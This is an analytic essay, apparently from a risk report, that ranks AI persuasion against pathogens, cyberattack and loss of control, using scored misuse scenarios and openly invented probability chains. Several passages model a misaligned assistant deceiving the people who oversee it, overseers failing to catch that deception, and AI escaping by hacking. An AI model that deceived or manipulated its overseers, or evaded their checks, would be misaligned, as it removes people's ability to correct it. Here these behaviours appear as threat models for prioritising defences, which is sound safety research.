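Martin's report rates thirteen scenarios in which people misuse advanced AI, scoring each out of ten for plausibility over the next decade or two and for severity. A severity of ten means that existential catastrophe, the irreversible loss of humanity's long-term potential, is certain. Persuasion is important in several of the scenarios but not in the two about war.

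| Scenario | What persuasion does in it | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Strings | Spreads a totalitarian ideology around the world | 3 | 5 |
| Hell on Earth | Spreads ideologies that glorify suffering | 2 | 8 |
| Unchallengeable Monopoly | Helps an AI company escape regulation | 6 | 3 |
| 21st Century Visigoths | Recruits skilled people for attacks with bioweapons and other cheap weapons | 5 | 8 |
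| 60 Second War | Nothing important | 4 | 9 |
| Catalytic Conflict | Nothing important | 5 | 7 |

Multiplying the two scores gives a crude ranking. The products are between 15 and 18 for the top three rows, which depend mainly on persuasion, and between 35 and 40 for the other three, which are war scenarios. The persuasion scenarios therefore score about half as high as the war scenarios or less. But persuasion also contributes to the scenario with the highest product, 21st Century Visigoths (40), where it helps to find the people who make the weapons used to kill.

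These numbers are weak evidence. Martin describes them as initial intuitions, and a score of six need not mean twice the probability of a three. They also exclude misaligned AI, so they don't cover the risk from deceptive AI advisers.

Martin called persuasion tools a "wild card" and thought effective ones were still speculative. Later experiments have largely removed that doubt for short conversations. But they probably make the Silent Strings scenario only slightly more plausible, because it also requires many states and interest groups to cooperate for years and people in very different cultures to accept the same ideology. Martin thought a totalitarian takeover of the world would require either overwhelming force or extremely effective persuasion, and an average shift of 13 points that mostly fades is far from extremely effective.

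### Cause and contributor

The Visigoths scenario shows that persuasion's rank depends on which catastrophes we attribute to it. If an AI recruits a biologist who then releases a virus, most people would say that the virus caused the catastrophe, even though it wouldn't have happened without the persuasion. We can rank persuasion by the catastrophes it mainly causes, or by all the catastrophes that wouldn't have happened without it.

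The second measure is more useful for deciding what to prevent, but it makes double counting easy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) avoids the problem for existential risk as a whole by dividing it into two parts that cannot overlap:

Total risk = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Here a catastrophe is a sudden disaster, and *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss after one. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and *Q* is 90%, it contributes 0.2% to the risk of permanent loss. A further 0.3% chance that people gradually lose control without a catastrophe would bring the total to 0.5%.

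Persuasion could affect every part of this formula. It could help start the disaster, make recovery less likely by turning the survivors against each other, or help make people gradually dependent on AI. But each possible future counts only once in the total, however many ways persuasion contributed to it.

A contributor can also look important merely because its definition is broad. Poor public judgement and people's failure to take catastrophic risks seriously enough both contribute to nearly every catastrophe, but neither should be ranked against dangers such as pathogens. To estimate how much AI persuasion contributes to poor judgement, we would need to know how much better people's judgement would be without it, and nobody has measured this.

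### A worked ranking

All the probabilities in this example are invented. They cover ten years and two routes to catastrophe: a campaign to change public opinion, and a misaligned assistant that misleads the people who oversee it. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps in its route have happened.

| Link | Public campaign | Misaligned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| An actor exists and tries | 100% | 10% |
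| Ability to persuade under good conditions | 90% | 90% |
| Exposure | 10% | 90% |
| Acceptance | 50% | 50% |
| Durability until the person acts | 30% | 90% |
| A choice that can lead to catastrophe | 20% | 30% |
| Nobody corrects the error in time | 30% | 30% |
| Whole chain | 0.08% | 0.33% |

Together, the routes give a risk of about 0.41%. Suppose the risk is 2% for loss of control to an AI that needs no human help, 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.3% for cyberattack. Persuasion then ranks third as a main cause, well behind pathogens and slightly ahead of cyberattack.

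We can rank persuasive AI as a contributor to catastrophe by imagining 10,000 possible futures with these risks. In this invented example, a catastrophe happens in 371 of them, and the main cause in 200 of those is loss of control without human help. The table divides up the other 171 and adds a second count, which is also invented.

| | Main cause | Catastrophes that would not have happened without it |
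|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 100 | 130 |
| AI persuasion | 41 | 114 |
| Cyberattack | 30 | 140 |

The 114 cases for persuasion include 50 in which damaged judgement kept people from stopping a dangerous AI, 20 in which AI recruited someone who made a pathogen, and three cyberattacks. The counts for the other two risks also include catastrophes with a different main cause. The 130 for pathogens include 30 in which a misaligned AI used disease as a weapon, and the 140 for cyberattack include 100 in which such an AI escaped by hacking.

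Comparing persuasion's 114 with the 100 in the first column for pathogens would wrongly suggest that persuasion is the greater danger, because the 114 includes persuasion's indirect effects and the 100 leaves out those of pathogens. In the second column, pathogens are still ahead of persuasion, but by only about 14%, whereas in the first they are more than twice as large. Cyberattack moves from last place to first. The second column adds up to 384, more than the total number of catastrophes, because some needed more than one of the three. We can therefore use it to compare what prevention would achieve, but its sum is not the total risk.

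### The change that matters most

Doubling any link doubles the result for its chain, so the most important links are those in the larger chain with the most room to change. Ability is no longer one of them, because Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that AI can already out-persuade experts under good conditions. Raising ability from 90% to 100% would increase the total only from 0.41% to about 0.45%. A better persuader would matter more if it also made people more likely to accept a demanding request. Raising the assistant's acceptance from 50% to 90% would bring the total to 0.67%, which would still rank third.

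The rank depends much more on the chance that nobody corrects a trusted assistant's error in time. Almost any value for that chance is defensible, because nobody has measured how often overseers would catch such an assistant's deception. If the chance is 95%, the total rises to about 1.1% and persuasion moves up to second place, just ahead of pathogens. If it is 5%, the total falls to 0.14% and persuasion drops to last.

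Raising the chance of a misaligned assistant from 10% to 30% would also put persuasion just ahead of pathogens. But it would presumably triple the risk of losing control to an AI that needs no human help, from 2% to 6%. Persuasion would then trail the largest risk by more percentage points than before. Becoming more worried about misalignment in general is therefore little reason to give persuasion a larger share of attention.

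*Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the main limit on existing persuasion is the time available for personal conversation, and that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than strangers do. If people came to spend as much time with AI as with a partner, two links in the public campaign's chain might strengthen, with exposure rising to 40% and durability to 60%. The chain would then be eight times as likely to hold, and the total would be about 0.98%, almost level with pathogens, without any improvement in the AI's skill.

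Priority also depends on what people can do about each risk. Suppose independent checks on the assistant's advice cut the chance that an error goes uncorrected from 30% to 5%. The total risk from persuasion would then fall by about 0.27 percentage points. To match that reduction, people would have to eliminate more than a quarter of the risk from pathogens. If the checks cost less, they should come first even though persuasion ranks lower, provided that the assistant can't influence the people or systems that do the checking.
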